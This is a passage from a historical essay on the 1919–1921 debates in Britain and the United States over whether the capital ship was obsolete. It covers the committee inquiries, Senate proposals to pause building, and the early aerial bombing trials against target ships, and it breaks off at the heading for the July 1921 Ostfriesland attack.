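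A weakness in the committee's argument is its definition of a capital ship as the highest form of self-contained warship of its day, able to destroy anything in range while remaining almost invulnerable. Some ship will nearly always meet that definition, but particular types still become obsolete, as the oared galley and the wooden ship of the line did, and a critic could say that the battleship was about to follow. The committee did go on to consider each threat separately.

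They pointed out that submarines had made many attacks during the war with few successes, even though the defence had little beyond the ram and a towed explosive charge. They admitted that the campaign against merchant ships might have absorbed German energies and that later German crews had lacked training. They expected submarines to become faster and stronger, and their torpedoes harder to see, but they also expected surface ships to be able to find them. They concluded that the danger would not grow, provided that the navy kept working on countermeasures and new ships could stay upright after heavy damage below the waterline.

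The committee noted that a bomber had to get above its target and that only large numbers could make up for poor accuracy. When the German battle cruiser *Goeben* ran aground in the Dardanelles, airmen dropped more than twenty bombs on her but hit her only twice, with small bombs that did no material damage. Heavier bombs needed aircraft too large for a carrier to hold in sufficient numbers, and the carrier itself was easy to disable. The committee did not rule out the flying boat, which needed no carrier. Its verdict applied only until aircraft improved beyond anything probable "in the near future".

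The committee thought the mine was a passive weapon that would restrict a fleet's movements more than it sank ships. It believed that the paravane, a device towed from the bow that caught and cut mine moorings, had already made mines less effective, and that a single mine was unlikely to destroy a capital ship if designers paid attention to the underwater hull. This looks too optimistic, because in October 1914 one mine had sunk HMS *Audacious*, a modern battleship barely a year old. That loss also contradicts the committee's general claim that mines and torpedoes had succeeded only against old types and methods.

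They were just as confident about fast motor boats with torpedoes, which could work only in moderate seas and needed a tow to within about 40 miles of the target. Such boats had sunk the modern Austro-Hungarian battleship *Szent István* in June 1918. Gas was the threat they knew least about. They thought it might enter a ship by cloud, shell, bomb, torpedo or mine, and said that with experiments, training and proper equipment it should not be very difficult to deal with. They gave more attention to an unmanned explosive boat that an aircraft steered by wireless. One aircraft could already control two boats, and eight might attack together. They did not consider it a great menace yet but wanted research to continue without a break.

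The committee also considered battleships that could submerge, but rejected them because they would be larger, more expensive and easier to cripple. It concluded that the capital ship "is and will remain a necessity for naval warfare". It held that only a better-handled or better-equipped fleet could beat a good one, and that the presence of the Grand Fleet's capital ships had brought about the German navy's collapse. The preface dealt almost entirely with what might sink a capital ship and barely addressed the complaint that such ships could not protect trade from submarines.

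### Bulges and sound detection

The committee's confidence about the submarine rested on two inventions. One was the anti-torpedo bulge, a long chamber built along the outside of the hull below the waterline. A torpedo explodes against the bulge's outer skin, a few feet from the main hull, and the blast loses part of its force in the space between. The hull may still leak, but the ship is more likely to stay upright. The navy had used bulges during the war, and in 1917 the old cruiser *Grafton*, which had them, survived a torpedo in the Mediterranean. The *Hood* had them too. But the *Grafton*'s survival does not show how a battleship would fare after several hits, and bulges along the side do not protect the rudder and propellers. The Admiralty gave the committee secret papers on the subject, which outsiders could not check. Scott asked whether any ship could withstand half a ton of explosive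 with a delayed fuse, and nobody could answer from battle experience.

Sound offered a way to find a submarine before it fired. Wartime escorts used the hydrophone, an underwater microphone that picked up the noise of a submarine's motors. It worked poorly when the listening ship was moving, because the ship's own noise masked the target's, and a submarine that lay still made almost no noise. A newer method, which the British called asdic, sent out a pulse of sound and timed the echo. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo that returns after two seconds came from an object 1,500 metres away. Scientists had obtained echoes from submarines by 1918, too late for use in the war.

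In March 1920 the committee described detection devices as only slightly better than those of the war and said that nobody could foresee their range or accuracy. It still thought it reasonable to expect that ships would generally detect a nearby submarine, and added that the importance of this could not be exaggerated. Better listening would also help submarines, which might then attack without raising a periscope. According to the newspaper report *Naval Matters*, Lieutenant King-Hall, in a lecture that Sturdee chaired, put the submarine's odds at seven to three the previous year and expected only six to seven by 1930, partly because he thought a detector was likely. Such figures were guesses. The navy had lost no modern battleship to a submarine, but its forecast that this would continue depended on equipment that no fleet yet had.

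### December 1920

The critics renewed their attacks when the Admiralty's wish for new battleships became known. Scott's interview appeared on 7 December. From 10 to 14 December The Times ran articles by Rear-Admiral S. S. Hall, who had commanded the submarine service during the war. Hall made the argument about trade that Scott had missed in 1914. He quoted Jellicoe's statement that the submarine campaign had brought the British people closer to ruin than at any time for 200 years, and a 1910 Admiralty paper that called interruption of trade a more serious danger than invasion. Dominion's *Naval Warfare* (1920) summarised Hall as saying that the Grand Fleet was "impotent whilst we hovered on the fringe of disaster".

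Hall expected the next war to bring submarines with long range and guns heavy enough to sink merchant ships. He called them submersible Emdens, after the German cruiser that had raided shipping in the Indian Ocean in 1914. Gamble quotes him as saying that against them "capital ships can do nothing to assist in the protection of trade."

Hall was right that battleships had not beaten the submarine, and the committee's preface did not answer his point. But his claim that they had done "nothing" ignored the cover they gave to convoys, and the submarine cruiser, like the navy's detectors, was still a device of the future. Spindler judged in 1926 that the larger boats built since the war had brought nothing radically new. Hall also reported a firm belief that Germany would have won by turning its submarines on warships, which is hard to reconcile with his account of how near it came to winning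 by attacking merchant ships. He explained this by noting that the attacks on merchant ships had angered neutral countries and brought the United States into the war. That political damage was one reason why the British later proposed at Washington to abolish submarines.

Other critics wanted smaller changes. Charles Domville-Fife, a former officer with experience of hunting submarines, predicted that several boats would attack a large ship at once from different directions. He proposed that battleships should never sail without destroyers, which would keep the battleship but add to its cost. Conservative, Liberal and Labour papers joined the argument, and The Times reprinted its part of the debate in a shilling pamphlet, *The future of navies* (1920).

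Gamble lists Scott and Hall's campaign among the things that made an inquiry into the capital ship thinkable. The dates weaken the case for Hall, because Lloyd George had settled on an inquiry by 7 December and the Cabinet agreed to it the next day, two days before Hall's articles began. The prime minister probably got the idea partly from his Cabinet secretary, Hankey. Archibald Hurd, the naval correspondent of the Daily Telegraph, had proposed something similar to Hankey. Ministers received Hall's articles afterwards, as a paper for the committee that was to hear the evidence. In Washington, Josephus Daniels told reporters that foreign governments' decisions would not affect the American building programme.

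## Two official inquiries: the British Cabinet and the US Senate, 1920–1921

Lloyd George was trying to cut spending when he proposed an inquiry into the capital ship. On 20 November 1920 Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, complained to the Cabinet's Finance Committee that the armed services were exceeding the £135 million a year that ministers had set for them in 1919. Together they now expected to spend £255 million. Chamberlain warned that if Britain joined a building race with the United States, all hope of a smaller navy budget would disappear indefinitely. Nine days later the committee asked the Treasury to work out a cut of at least £100 million.

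Gamble, who reconstructed these weeks from the Cabinet papers, shows how carefully Lloyd George chose his audience. Lloyd George first proposed an inquiry to the Finance Committee, on which no service minister sat, and took it to the full Cabinet the next day with the committee's support. He spoke of comparing "big and small ships" without saying which small ships he meant, which left the Admiralty with no rival weapon to attack. An inquiry would also delay British spending. He told the committee that if Britain announced one and restated the One-Power Standard, President Wilson's government would probably defer its own programme until it knew the result, but the Americans went on building.

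On 14 December Lloyd George took the question to the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed strategy, and asked who the likely enemy was. Only the United States and Japan had formidable navies, and both were friendly. He thought that Britain could not fight the Americans, because Canada had "an indefensible border" and a building race might be ruinous. Britain also owed them about £1,000 million in war loans. Andrew Bonar Law, the Conservative leader and Lloyd George's chief partner in the coalition, expected new British ships to arouse American pride and wanted a diplomatic solution. The committee agreed to ask the ambassador in Washington about the prospects for limiting armaments. Ministers were therefore exploring a naval agreement before they had heard any witness on bombs or torpedoes.

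Lloyd George had some doubts about the ship itself. He told the same meeting that the submarine "nearly became a determining factor in the war". On 20 December Hankey wrote in his diary that the prime minister "wants to be able to prove that the Capital Ship is doomed." This is the best evidence that Lloyd George doubted the battleship, but it also suggests that he had not yet found the proof and badly wanted it, since it would have saved him the cost of eight new ships. Hankey, who had helped him plan the inquiry, found the Admiralty's arguments incontrovertible. Churchill also wanted a hearing, but he leaned towards the Admiralty's view and thought that hearing evidence would make it easier to refute the newspapers.

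### The committee and its witnesses

From the end of December, Bonar Law chaired a subcommittee whose other members were Walter Long, Beatty, Churchill, Sir Robert Horne (President of the Board of Trade) and Sir Eric Geddes (Minister of Transport). Bonar Law told the Commons in February that the subcommittee was considering the capital ship in the light of recent science and the experience of the war, and that the House would not see its report (Hansard, 1921).

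*Naval Problems* (1921), a London cable printed in the Auckland Star, blamed the committee's deadlock on its "predominantly civilian character". That was hardly fair, since Long was First Lord, and Churchill and Geddes had held the post before him. Beatty was a party to the dispute, yet he sat on the committee, supplied five of its papers and discussed the list of witnesses with Hankey. Roger Keyes, a witness who had commanded the naval force at Dover, advised the naval staff not to call Admiral Fremantle until Fremantle had decided that the submarine would not displace the battleship.

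Two people who might have changed the discussion did not appear. Percy Scott refused because he suspected that the Admiralty wanted to limit his freedom to speak. Sir Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, the navy's chief constructor, knew more than anyone about the anti-torpedo bulge, but Beatty did not call him. Gamble suggests that Beatty may have feared questions about the cost of docks wide enough for ships with bulges.

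Beatty's main argument was that a new battleship would last about twenty years and remain the chief weapon at sea throughout. He wanted a slow, steady building programme to keep the specialised firms in business. Armstrong had closed its armour works near Manchester, and Vickers had taken a contract to make 7,600 tons of armour plate for Japan. He also made a newer argument, that the Dominions (the self-governing parts of the empire, such as Canada and Australia) would provide light cruisers, submarines, bases and fuel, while the Royal Navy kept one fast main fleet that could go wherever trouble started. The eight new ships would be the core of that fleet.

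Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the Assistant Chief of the Naval Staff, was the Admiralty's chief witness on aircraft. He said that airmen would struggle to find a fleet at sea and to gather enough aircraft over it, and that aircraft able to fly from ships carried only small loads. He added that their bombs burst on the armour before going through it, which wasted most of the explosion on the upper parts of the ship. An Admiralty paper went further and claimed that anti-aircraft fire would make air attack useless, though the war had provided very little evidence either way.

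Sir Hugh Trenchard, the Chief of the Air Staff, suggested that the air force could take over the defence against invasion. If the country concentrated on developing aircraft, he thought, the capital ship would in time become "an insurance for which we cannot afford to pay the premiums." Major-General Sir Frederick Sykes, his retired predecessor, went further. He expected every kind of warship to be obsolete soon and thought that new inventions might make battleships useless before they were finished. Rear-Admiral Charles de Bartolomé, who had been responsible for the navy's ships and equipment as Third Sea Lord during the war, agreed that the new technologies were promising enough to justify deferring capital ships. His opinion probably counted for more than Sykes's because he had no reason to promote the air force.

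Horne energetically supported the airmen. He predicted that ten or fifteen aircraft attacking together with torpedoes would defeat a ship of the *Hood* type, and that the attackers could bring their own fighters if the defenders sent up theirs. He had no naval expertise and could point to no battleship that aircraft had sunk at sea. In January 1921 his prediction was an informed guess, as was the Admiralty's promise about guns. Twenty years later Japanese airmen sank a British battleship and a battle cruiser off Malaya, though with several times as many aircraft as he had predicted.

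The evidence on submarines was more heated. Geddes asked Captain Max Horton, who had commanded several in the war, about the magnetic torpedo, which was designed to explode in response to a ship's steel hull. Horton said that the press had exaggerated such devices "out of all proportion" to what they would do in war, and that their advocates had little experience at sea and did not understand how hard it was to bring them into action. That was a poor description of Rear-Admiral Hall, who had run the submarine service. When Keyes claimed that the navy had overcome the submarine by 1918, and credited mines more than convoys, Geddes, who had been First Lord at the time, said that he was "amazed". He believed that the submarine had been growing more dangerous again in the last months of the war.

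Bonar Law asked the best questions about what battleships were for. He asked Keyes to imagine a war with the United States. Keyes said he would take the fleet to Bermuda. The fleet could escort a large convoy, but he admitted that he could not keep the sea route to Canada open all the time. "You would lose the war and lose Canada for the time being," Bonar Law replied. He then asked whether smaller ships, aircraft and submarines could threaten American trade just as well. The exchange damaged the case of the Admiralty, which wanted the new ships largely because the Americans were building. But Lloyd George had already said that Britain could not fight the United States, and no type of warship would have protected Canada's land border. Bonar Law had shown that there was little point in arming against the United States, but he had not shown that the battleship no longer worked.

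### Richmond's case for waiting

Rear-Admiral Herbert Richmond, president of the Royal Naval College at Greenwich, believed in battleships but was the doubters' most useful witness. In November 1920 Beatty asked him for arguments that the navy needed battleships. Richmond wrote in his diary that this was the wrong way to investigate anything, because one ought to be trying "to find out what was right." He also thought that the Post-War Questions Committee had made assertions without examining what the big ships had done in the war. In December he gave his own views to Hankey for the prime minister, without telling his superiors.

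Richmond told the committee that the capital ship was still the basis of sea power, that submarines could not seriously interfere with it in open waters, and that Britain must have some. But he argued that Britain also needed cruisers, flotillas of small craft and bases in the right places, and that its ability to pay for any of these depended on restoring its credit and trade. If the country could not afford all this together with the great ships, "the great ships will be useless." Gamble points out that Richmond assumed the only other countries with threatening battle fleets were Japan and the United States, both recent allies, so there was time to think. Richmond would have used that time to research and try out new weapons and tactics. He thought that building something bigger than the latest American ship would not solve the problem, but that a much smaller battleship might, because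 Britain could afford enough of them for its duties around the world.

In his diary he imagined the alternative, fleets of thirty or more capital ships at £8 million each. Thirty would have cost £240 million, nearly three times the whole navy budget for 1920–21. He guessed that by 1930 a fleet might have a few heavy ships and "a host of cruisers".

Richmond's argument held even if the battleship was not obsolete. A government that has no enemy in view and does not know which weapons will matter in ten years can reasonably keep its money until it knows more, particularly when the alternative is a ship that will last for twenty. The Admiralty replied that a capital ship took about three and a half years to build, and that each year without orders left fewer firms able to make one. This was a serious objection, as Britain had to buy armour plate from the Škoda works in Czechoslovakia when it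 rearmed in the 1930s.

His proposal for a smaller battleship was less convincing. An American ship of 43,000 tons would have outgunned it, and by Amery's rule the heavier ship would have won. The idea made much more sense if the other powers also agreed to build smaller ships.

### Two reports on facing pages

The committee finished in March 1921 without reaching agreement. It printed two sets of conclusions on facing pages, Bonar Law's on the left and Beatty's on the right.

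| | Bonar Law, Geddes and Horne | Beatty, with Churchill and Long |
|---|---|---|
| Is the capital ship obsolete? | They found no adequate evidence that it was | No. It "remains the material basis of sea-power" |
| Should Britain build now? | Of "doubtful expediency", given the size and cost of the ships | Yes, "without delay", to keep the One-Power Standard |
| What they relied on | Chiefly Richmond and Bartolomé, who both advised against building now | The naval witnesses, and the claim that new weapons had not weakened the ship's position |
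| A war with Japan | Britain would need a naval base at Singapore | The same |

Bonar Law and his two allies wanted to save money, and the prime minister wanted proof that the battleship was obsolete. Bonar Law's group did not claim that it was, although Sykes had told them it nearly was. They relied mainly on Richmond, whose advice they could follow without judging between the airmen and the admirals. Churchill complained that Bonar Law had put "undue emphasis" on whatever evidence there was against the battleship, and thought that the Admiralty had proved its case overwhelmingly.

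Still, a lack of adequate evidence that a ship is obsolete does not show that it is sound. Three senior ministers had declined to endorse the First Sea Lord's view on a naval question, which would have been hard to imagine before 1914. Gamble emphasizes this, but he concedes that the inquiry slightly strengthened the Admiralty's position. No witness had produced a credible alternative to a fleet based on capital ships, and nobody had disproved the Admiralty's claim that Britain needed four new ones to stay level with the United States.

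In late January the Daily Chronicle reported that the committee had decided against big ships, while it was still taking evidence. According to Hansard, Bonar Law told members on 22 February that there was no decision yet and that it would be premature to approach other powers about a conference until a new American government took office. Warren Harding was due to succeed Wilson on 4 March.

### The battle cruisers of 1921

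The Admiralty had planned to spend £9 million on the four battle cruisers in 1921–22, but the government's estimates of March 1921 included only £2.5 million to replace obsolete ships, most of it for these four. Matthew Wright, a historian writing for the website Navy General Board, puts the initial funding at £15 million. He may have mistaken the Admiralty's forecast of the average yearly cost of the whole eight-ship programme, which was roughly that amount, for the sum Parliament was voting. According to Wright, when the Admiralty tried to order guns and armour, which took longest to make, Chamberlain refused because the Cabinet had not confirmed the spending.

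The Cabinet confirmed the decision on 20 July, after Harding had told the powers he wanted a conference. The Dominions had just offered about £2.2 million from their share of German reparations, little more than a gesture. Horne, who had by then succeeded Chamberlain as Chancellor, had told the inquiry that a few torpedo planes could beat the *Hood*, but his recorded warning to the Cabinet in July was about the heavy cost.

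Amery defended the ships in the Commons on 3 August. According to Hansard, he said that nothing had emerged from the Admiralty's investigation or Bonar Law's to change the "universally accepted conclusion" that sea power rested on the capital ship. This was close to the truth on obsolescence, but members had not seen the report and could not know that half the committee had advised against building. Amery saw no reason to wait for the Washington conference, because he thought four British ships could make no difference to it. He added that officers and men needed ships they could trust, and that further delay might leave the country without the means to build any.

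Members who agreed on the value of the capital ship disagreed about the vote to build four more. Asquith accepted the experts' view of the ship but had "grave doubts" about building the four, a position very close to Bonar Law's. Another member, who had ties to an armaments firm, called himself a confirmed believer in the surface ship and the gun. Yet in March he had argued that Britain need not start any capital ships that year because a yard could finish one in two and a half years, though he would defer to the Admiralty's estimate. Rear-Admiral Murray Sueter, a pioneer of naval flying, doubted the value of the capital ship and said that small craft and aircraft could defend the coast without it. He wanted Britain to suspend the battle cruisers and let its delegate lay that "key card on the table" at Washington. The Labour spokesman, who opposed the vote, suspected that the government was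 building the ships to keep the armaments firms in business.

The House approved the money. The Royal Museums Greenwich catalogue entry *G3 class battlecruiser (not built)* records an Admiralty Board stamp of 12 August on one of the design drawings, so the design was ready when Harding's formal invitation went out. The date of the orders is less certain. According to Wright, three shipyards received theirs on 24 October and the fourth, Beardmore, on 1 November. Navypedia, a reference site on warships, gives 26 October for all four. The Admiralty's spokesman told the Commons in July 1923 that it had ordered all four in October, which fits Navypedia better, although he may have been speaking loosely. According to Navypedia, the Cabinet suspended the orders on 18 November. If that is right, the ships were on order for about three weeks, and the Cabinet stopped them six days after Hughes opened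 the conference with his offer to scrap American ships. When a member asked in December what stopping them would cost, Amery could not give a total. Hansard (1921) records that Joseph Kenworthy, who had pressed the government all year to hold back, asked Amery whether he now wished he had taken that advice. The Cabinet cancelled the ships in February 1922, after the treaty.

Four months after the inquiry, the same government approved four of the largest warships Britain had ever planned, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ministers had lost faith in the battleship. Wright thinks the government never meant to build them. He believes the Cabinet wanted something more impressive to trade at Washington than old ships already awaiting disposal, and that ministers saw little risk of the conference failing. According to Navypedia, too, the battle cruisers were a bargaining counter, and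 the Cabinet would probably not have paid for them even if the talks had collapsed.

The dates fit this reading, but Lloyd George's remarks that summer fit it less well. On 2 August he told the Dominion leaders that going to Washington would be "a gross waste of time", and a few days later he predicted that the delegates would produce hot air, so he could hardly have been counting on the conference to relieve him of the ships. In October, Geddes's committee on public spending asked the Admiralty to consider postponing construction until after the conference, or laying down only two ships, but the orders went ahead that month. There was a plan for a bluff, but Gamble links it to other ships. On 21 October Churchill proposed announcing a "paper programme" to use in bargaining, and the obvious candidates were the four battleships that the Admiralty wanted for the following year and that the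 Cabinet had never authorised.

Ministers were most likely hedging. If the conference failed, they would have made a start on the ships, and if it succeeded, they would have lost very little. They did not need to trust the battleship to do this, because the Americans and Japanese plainly valued battle cruisers, which made the ships useful in bargaining. Lloyd George had told the Dominion leaders in July that Britain was building "so as not to be in a position to be dictated to diplomatically". The orders are therefore evidence against any claim that the Cabinet thought the battleship worthless. They reveal little about whether ministers shared the milder doubt in Bonar Law's report, because a minister who was unsure whether the ship had a future could have approved them for the same reasons.

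### Borah's six months

William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, raised a similar question in Washington. In December 1920 he called for a naval agreement with Britain and Japan. In January 1921 he proposed that the United States stop work on its building programme for six months while experts decided, in the light of the war, which types of ship were most useful. According to the Auckland Star's *Naval Holiday Unlikely* (1921), he told the Senate that finishing the capital ships alone would cost $640 million, which he called prohibitive. That was more than five times what the admiral in charge of construction had expected to need for the next year. Borah thought the country could either join an international agreement to disarm or build a navy able to defend it against any group of enemies. In either case, he argued, it should decide at once what sort of navy it needed.

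The question went to the General Board, the senior officers who had been recommending battleships for nearly two decades. Its president, Rear-Admiral Charles Badger, signed the reply, and Josephus Daniels approved it and sent it to the Senate's naval committee. A summary dated 8 February survives in *U.S. Told to Proceed with Sea Power Plan* (Utah Digital Newspapers). The officers called a six-month suspension "neither necessary nor advisable". They said that people who claimed aircraft and submarines had replaced the capital ship were asking the country to "accept hopes for accomplishments". They argued that every new weapon that had threatened the capital ship had met with a successful defence, and that it would be the height of folly for a sea power to change its practice because of theories about untried weapons.

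The Post-War Questions Committee had made the same appeal to history a year earlier. The American officers added that it was easy to lay a bomb on a ship's deck, set it off from a safe distance and "exclaim over the damage", but very different to drop the same bomb from the air under gunfire and attack by enemy aircraft. This was a reasonable criticism of the evidence then available, and the army's airmen tried to answer it by bombing the *Ostfriesland* that July.

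The officers also had reasons unrelated to the ship's merits. They said the board had aimed since 1903 at a navy equal to the strongest in the world. It wanted the United States to reject any pause or limit that would change the 1916 programme "in numbers, general types or dates of completion." They argued that the country would probably have to rely on its own preparedness, and that no nation had ever kept a large merchant fleet without a navy to protect it. They denied wanting an arms race and thought that equal armaments might slow the growth of navies. They attributed Britain's halt in construction to its large lead and its economic difficulties, and did not mention any British doubts about the battleship.

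Britain had also adopted equality as its standard, so the two policies were compatible in principle, and both countries could have met them with small fleets as easily as with large ones. The General Board would consider equality only at the size that Congress had already authorised. It was also willing to develop submarines, aircraft and carriers, provided that this did not delay the battleships.

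Most of the Senate's naval committee agreed with the officers. The surviving account of the majority's view comes from an opponent, Senator William King of Utah. The press article *Sen. King Opposes More Battleships* (Utah Digital Newspapers, 24 February) summarises his minority report. According to King, the majority held that battleships were still the backbone of naval power and that suspending construction would put the country at a disadvantage. He complained that they had relied entirely on the General Board, which he accused of "slavish adherence to the past" and of ignoring what the war had taught about aircraft and submarines. He also feared that continuing the programme would make a disarmament agreement much harder, perhaps impossible, to reach.

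King proposed a compromise in which the navy would finish five battleships and one battle cruiser and suspend eleven other major ships. The total of seventeen is one more than Congress had authorised in 1916, so he may have been counting the *California*, an earlier battleship that was still not in service. Stopping everything would have left the country with many expensive unfinished hulls, whereas his plan would have given the navy six modern ships whatever the experts decided about the rest.

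Officers outside the board might have supplied a case against it. Rear-Admiral Bradley Fiske, who had retired, had patented a torpedo-carrying aeroplane before the war. Rear-Admiral William Fullam, also retired, wanted the navy to give aircraft and submarines a far larger place. Admiral Sims was the best known of the three, and by the middle of the decade he ranked the fast aircraft carrier above the battleship. But he was no help to Borah on halting construction. In a speech in January 1921, which *Naval Problems* also reported, Sims said that disarmament was impossible for the present and that the United States should continue its construction programme until all nations agreed to give up their armies and navies.

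### The conference amendment

Borah's proposal to halt construction failed, but he revived his call for a conference as an amendment to the navy's funding bill. In late May the Senate unanimously passed the amendment, requesting that the president invite Britain and Japan to discuss limiting naval armaments. On 30 May Kenworthy asked Lloyd George whether Britain should stop new construction while it waited for the result. Viscount Curzon, another MP, pointed out that the American resolution did not refer to ships already under construction, and Lloyd George agreed (Hansard, 1921).

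That omission helps to explain the vote. A senator who supported the halt in January had to believe that the General Board might be wrong about battleships, and to accept delay on ships already under way while Japan continued to build. He could support the May amendment without having an opinion about submarines or aircraft and without stopping any work. Harding could accept it too. He had written during the winter that he would like to reduce armaments but that the country must maintain its navy as long as it needed one for defence.

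Doubt about the battleship was more useful in London because British ministers were still deciding whether to start building. While Bonar Law's committee sat, the Treasury did not have to pay for new ships, and ministers could wait without abandoning anything. The Americans had already begun, and stopping because of the same doubt would have left them with half-built ships and idle shipyards in a year of high unemployment. In London, a former First Lord could also contradict an admiral in person, whereas in Washington, at least by King's account, senators took their view from the officers who had recommended the programme.

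Borah himself stopped relying on the technical argument. In *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921*, Borah (1921) argued chiefly that taxes were discouraging business and that there was a danger of naval rivalry itself causing wars. After twenty years of naval competition between the United States and Japan, he wrote, a barren rock in the Pacific might be enough to start a war. He did not want disarmament to wait until the powers had settled their other quarrels, and he still objected to building while the diplomats talked, because "the din of building battleships will deafen the voices of the conferees."

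## The bombing of the Ostfriesland, July 1921

In February 1921 the General Board complained that setting off a bomb on a ship's deck proved nothing about dropping one from the air. Brigadier General William Mitchell, assistant chief of the army's Air Service and former commander of American air combat forces in France, had by then been offering for months to drop one. *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (Correll, 2008), an Air Force Magazine article sympathetic to him, recounts that he told Congress in 1920 that his service could sink any battleship that existed or could be built. British air officers made similar claims to Bonar Law's committee in the winter of 1920–21, but neither they nor Mitchell could point to a sunken battleship as evidence.

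Mitchell wanted an air force independent of the army and the navy, like Britain's Royal Air Force, and he hoped to get it by taking over coastal defence. The navy met threats at sea, the army was responsible up to the water's edge, and coastal defence took a large share of a shrinking defence budget. Mitchell argued that aeroplanes could stop an invader farther out, sooner and for less money. The navy's airmen feared that a single air service would absorb them. Alfred Johnson, the naval captain who directed the aircraft in the 1921 trials, wrote a history of them as a retired vice admiral, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* (1959). He held that the real issue was whether the navy would be free to develop its own air power.

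Mitchell claimed that the country could have 1,000 bombers for the price of one battleship, a figure that Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 1* (2019) calls dubious. In a planning meeting in May 1921, he valued a bomber at $60,000 or $70,000. At those prices, the $40 million commonly quoted for a battleship would have bought about 600 bombers. Bombers would still have been cheaper if a few of them could sink a battleship.

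### The Indiana

The navy had already tried to settle the question privately. In October and November 1920 it used the *Indiana*, a battleship from the war of 1898, as a target. Aircraft first dropped dummy bombs on her at anchor. The navy then set off fourteen charges of 200 to 600 pounds of TNT in the water around her. The thirteenth opened a seam in the hull, and she had to be run aground to stop her sinking. Finally, the navy set off bombs on board. One, which weighed 1,800 pounds and held 900 pounds of explosive, was placed next to the mounting of an 8-inch turret. It tore a hole in the main deck and wrecked much of the superstructure, but did little damage to the turret. The General Board's complaint also applied to this experiment.

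Captain William Leahy, who directed naval gunnery for the tests, concluded that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put one completely out of action. The navy published nothing until photographs of the damage appeared in London and New York in December. The two sides then argued over how accurate the bombing had been. The navy said 11 per cent of the dummy bombs had hit, while Correll says other evidence pointed to about 40 per cent. The charge that would have sunk the ship went off in the water beside her, although the photographs made the damage on deck look decisive.

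Mitchell told a House committee in January that he wanted a warship to attack and congressmen to watch. Daniels answered that he would gladly stand bareheaded on the deck of any battleship while Mitchell tried to bomb it. He meant a ship that was moving and shooting back. He left office in March, and newspapers later used the boast against the navy. Mitchell also made a better argument, reported by the New York Herald in February and reproduced on NavSource, a website on warships. He said that beyond 20,000 yards his bombs hit more often than shells did. That was the right comparison because naval guns often missed. At Jutland, by the usual estimate, only about three in a hundred heavy shells hit.

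### The rules

Under the peace settlement the United States had received a German battleship, a cruiser, three destroyers and six submarines, which it had to destroy or disarm by 9 August 1921. The navy planned to use them to learn what bombs of different sizes did to different ships, and in February it invited the army to take part.

The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921) includes minutes of two planning conferences held in May. Johnson found them in his old files and could not remember who had kept them, but they record Mitchell's objections at length, which is some reason to trust them. Captain Kurtz, speaking for the navy, said the main object was to learn the effect of the explosives rather than to test tactics. The attackers would therefore start with small bombs and work up to the largest, and inspectors would board the cruiser and the battleship between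 attacks. Mitchell said his men would "want to follow up our attacks and push it." Captain Watts, the navy's chief lawyer, replied that this was fine for destroying a ship, "but we want to determine the effect."

Each man described a sensible experiment, but one ship could not be used for both. Measuring the damage from a single bomb requires the attackers to stop after it hits, while measuring what an air attack can do requires them to keep going, because a crew under continuous attack has no time to plug holes.

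Mitchell's supporters later criticized the navy for several of the rules. Correll writes that the navy made success as difficult as possible by insisting on water at least 100 fathoms deep and rejecting two suitable places close to shore. According to the minutes, however, the navy wanted 50 fathoms, about 60 miles out. Mitchell suggested a place with 100 fathoms, 30 miles off Cape Hatteras, because a bomber could get home from there on one engine. A naval officer objected that this would require another air base, and Johnson adds that 100 fathoms was too deep to anchor a target. The distance made the attack harder and riskier for the army's land planes, but the navy had ordinary reasons for it.

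Mitchell had a stronger case about torpedoes. He asked for them at both meetings, and Kurtz said that the navy's orders left it no choice. The decision excluded torpedoes, which proved to be the aeroplane's best weapon against battleships when it began to sink them in 1940.

The rule that later accounts most often get wrong concerns the 2,000-pound bomb, the heaviest available. Correll writes that the army could make only two hits with it, and Orr (2021), in *100 Years Later*, a post for a US Navy museum, also describes two as the maximum. But according to Johnson, the War Department had asked for permission to make *at least* two, and in the minutes Mitchell describes the army's understanding as "not less than 2 hits." The rule guaranteed his airmen a chance to use the bomb. Mitchell also asked whether a bomb that burst in the water beside the ship would count as a hit, and Kurtz left that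 to the board of observers. If near misses did not count, Mitchell could keep dropping them and still be entitled to his two hits.

Johnson also knew that a near miss could damage a ship. During practice off Cuba, a 100-pound bomb had fallen close to a minesweeper, and the shock, travelling through the water and her pipes, had damaged her condenser. He told Mitchell about this aboard his flagship, and they agreed that near misses would probably do the target ships more harm than direct hits. At the end of the second conference Mitchell said everything was satisfactory, though he disliked starting the tests without ever having dropped a bomb on a ship.

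### From the submarine to the cruiser

The first live target was the submarine U-117, on 21 June. Three naval planes dropped twelve 163-pound bombs and hit her twice, and she sank in twelve minutes. These figures come from *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), an article published that October. Johnson deliberately left out the quarrels.

On 29 June the navy tested whether aircraft could find and hit a moving ship. The target was the old battleship *Iowa*, steered by radio somewhere between 50 and 100 miles off a 220-mile stretch of coast. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 2* (2019) reports that an army airship found her within two hours. Mitchell had lent only the airships and kept his bombers out of the test. Naval seaplanes then dropped about 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet and hit her twice as she zigzagged at roughly 6 knots, a quarter to a third of a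 battleship's normal speed.

The airmen hit the *Iowa* with two of 80 bombs. This rate of 2.5 per cent was about as good as the gunnery at Jutland, although it seemed to show that bombing was hopeless. Johnson argued that critics were also wrong to ignore the near misses, since the *Ostfriesland*, a larger ship, would have taken 15 hits from the same bombs. Many of the misses fell around the bow, which suggests that the airmen had overestimated the *Iowa*'s speed, an error that practice could correct. However, nobody was shooting at the airmen, and a bomber carried only one or two heavy bombs before it had to return, while a battleship could fire hundreds of shells in a battle.

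The army made its first attack on 13 July, when the navy let Mitchell bomb the destroyer G-102 more or less as he liked. Fighters flying at about 200 feet dropped 44 bombs of 25 pounds, meant to kill gunners, and 21 hit. In a real attack, the fighters would have been very easy targets for those gunners. Eleven Martin bombers then dropped 44 bombs of 300 pounds, and three hits sank her.

The light cruiser *Frankfurt* lasted longer. On 18 July army and navy planes dropped 74 bombs at her, with inspections in between, and hit her twelve times. None of the navy's 250-pound bombs that hit her exploded. Bombs that did explode on deck wrecked what was near them, but a single fairly heavy deck could stop the blast. She sank only after a 600-pound army bomb missed and exploded in the water alongside. The sinking surprised the navy, which had expected to finish her with gunfire, and should have made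 the result of the next test less of a shock.

### The attack on 20 and 21 July

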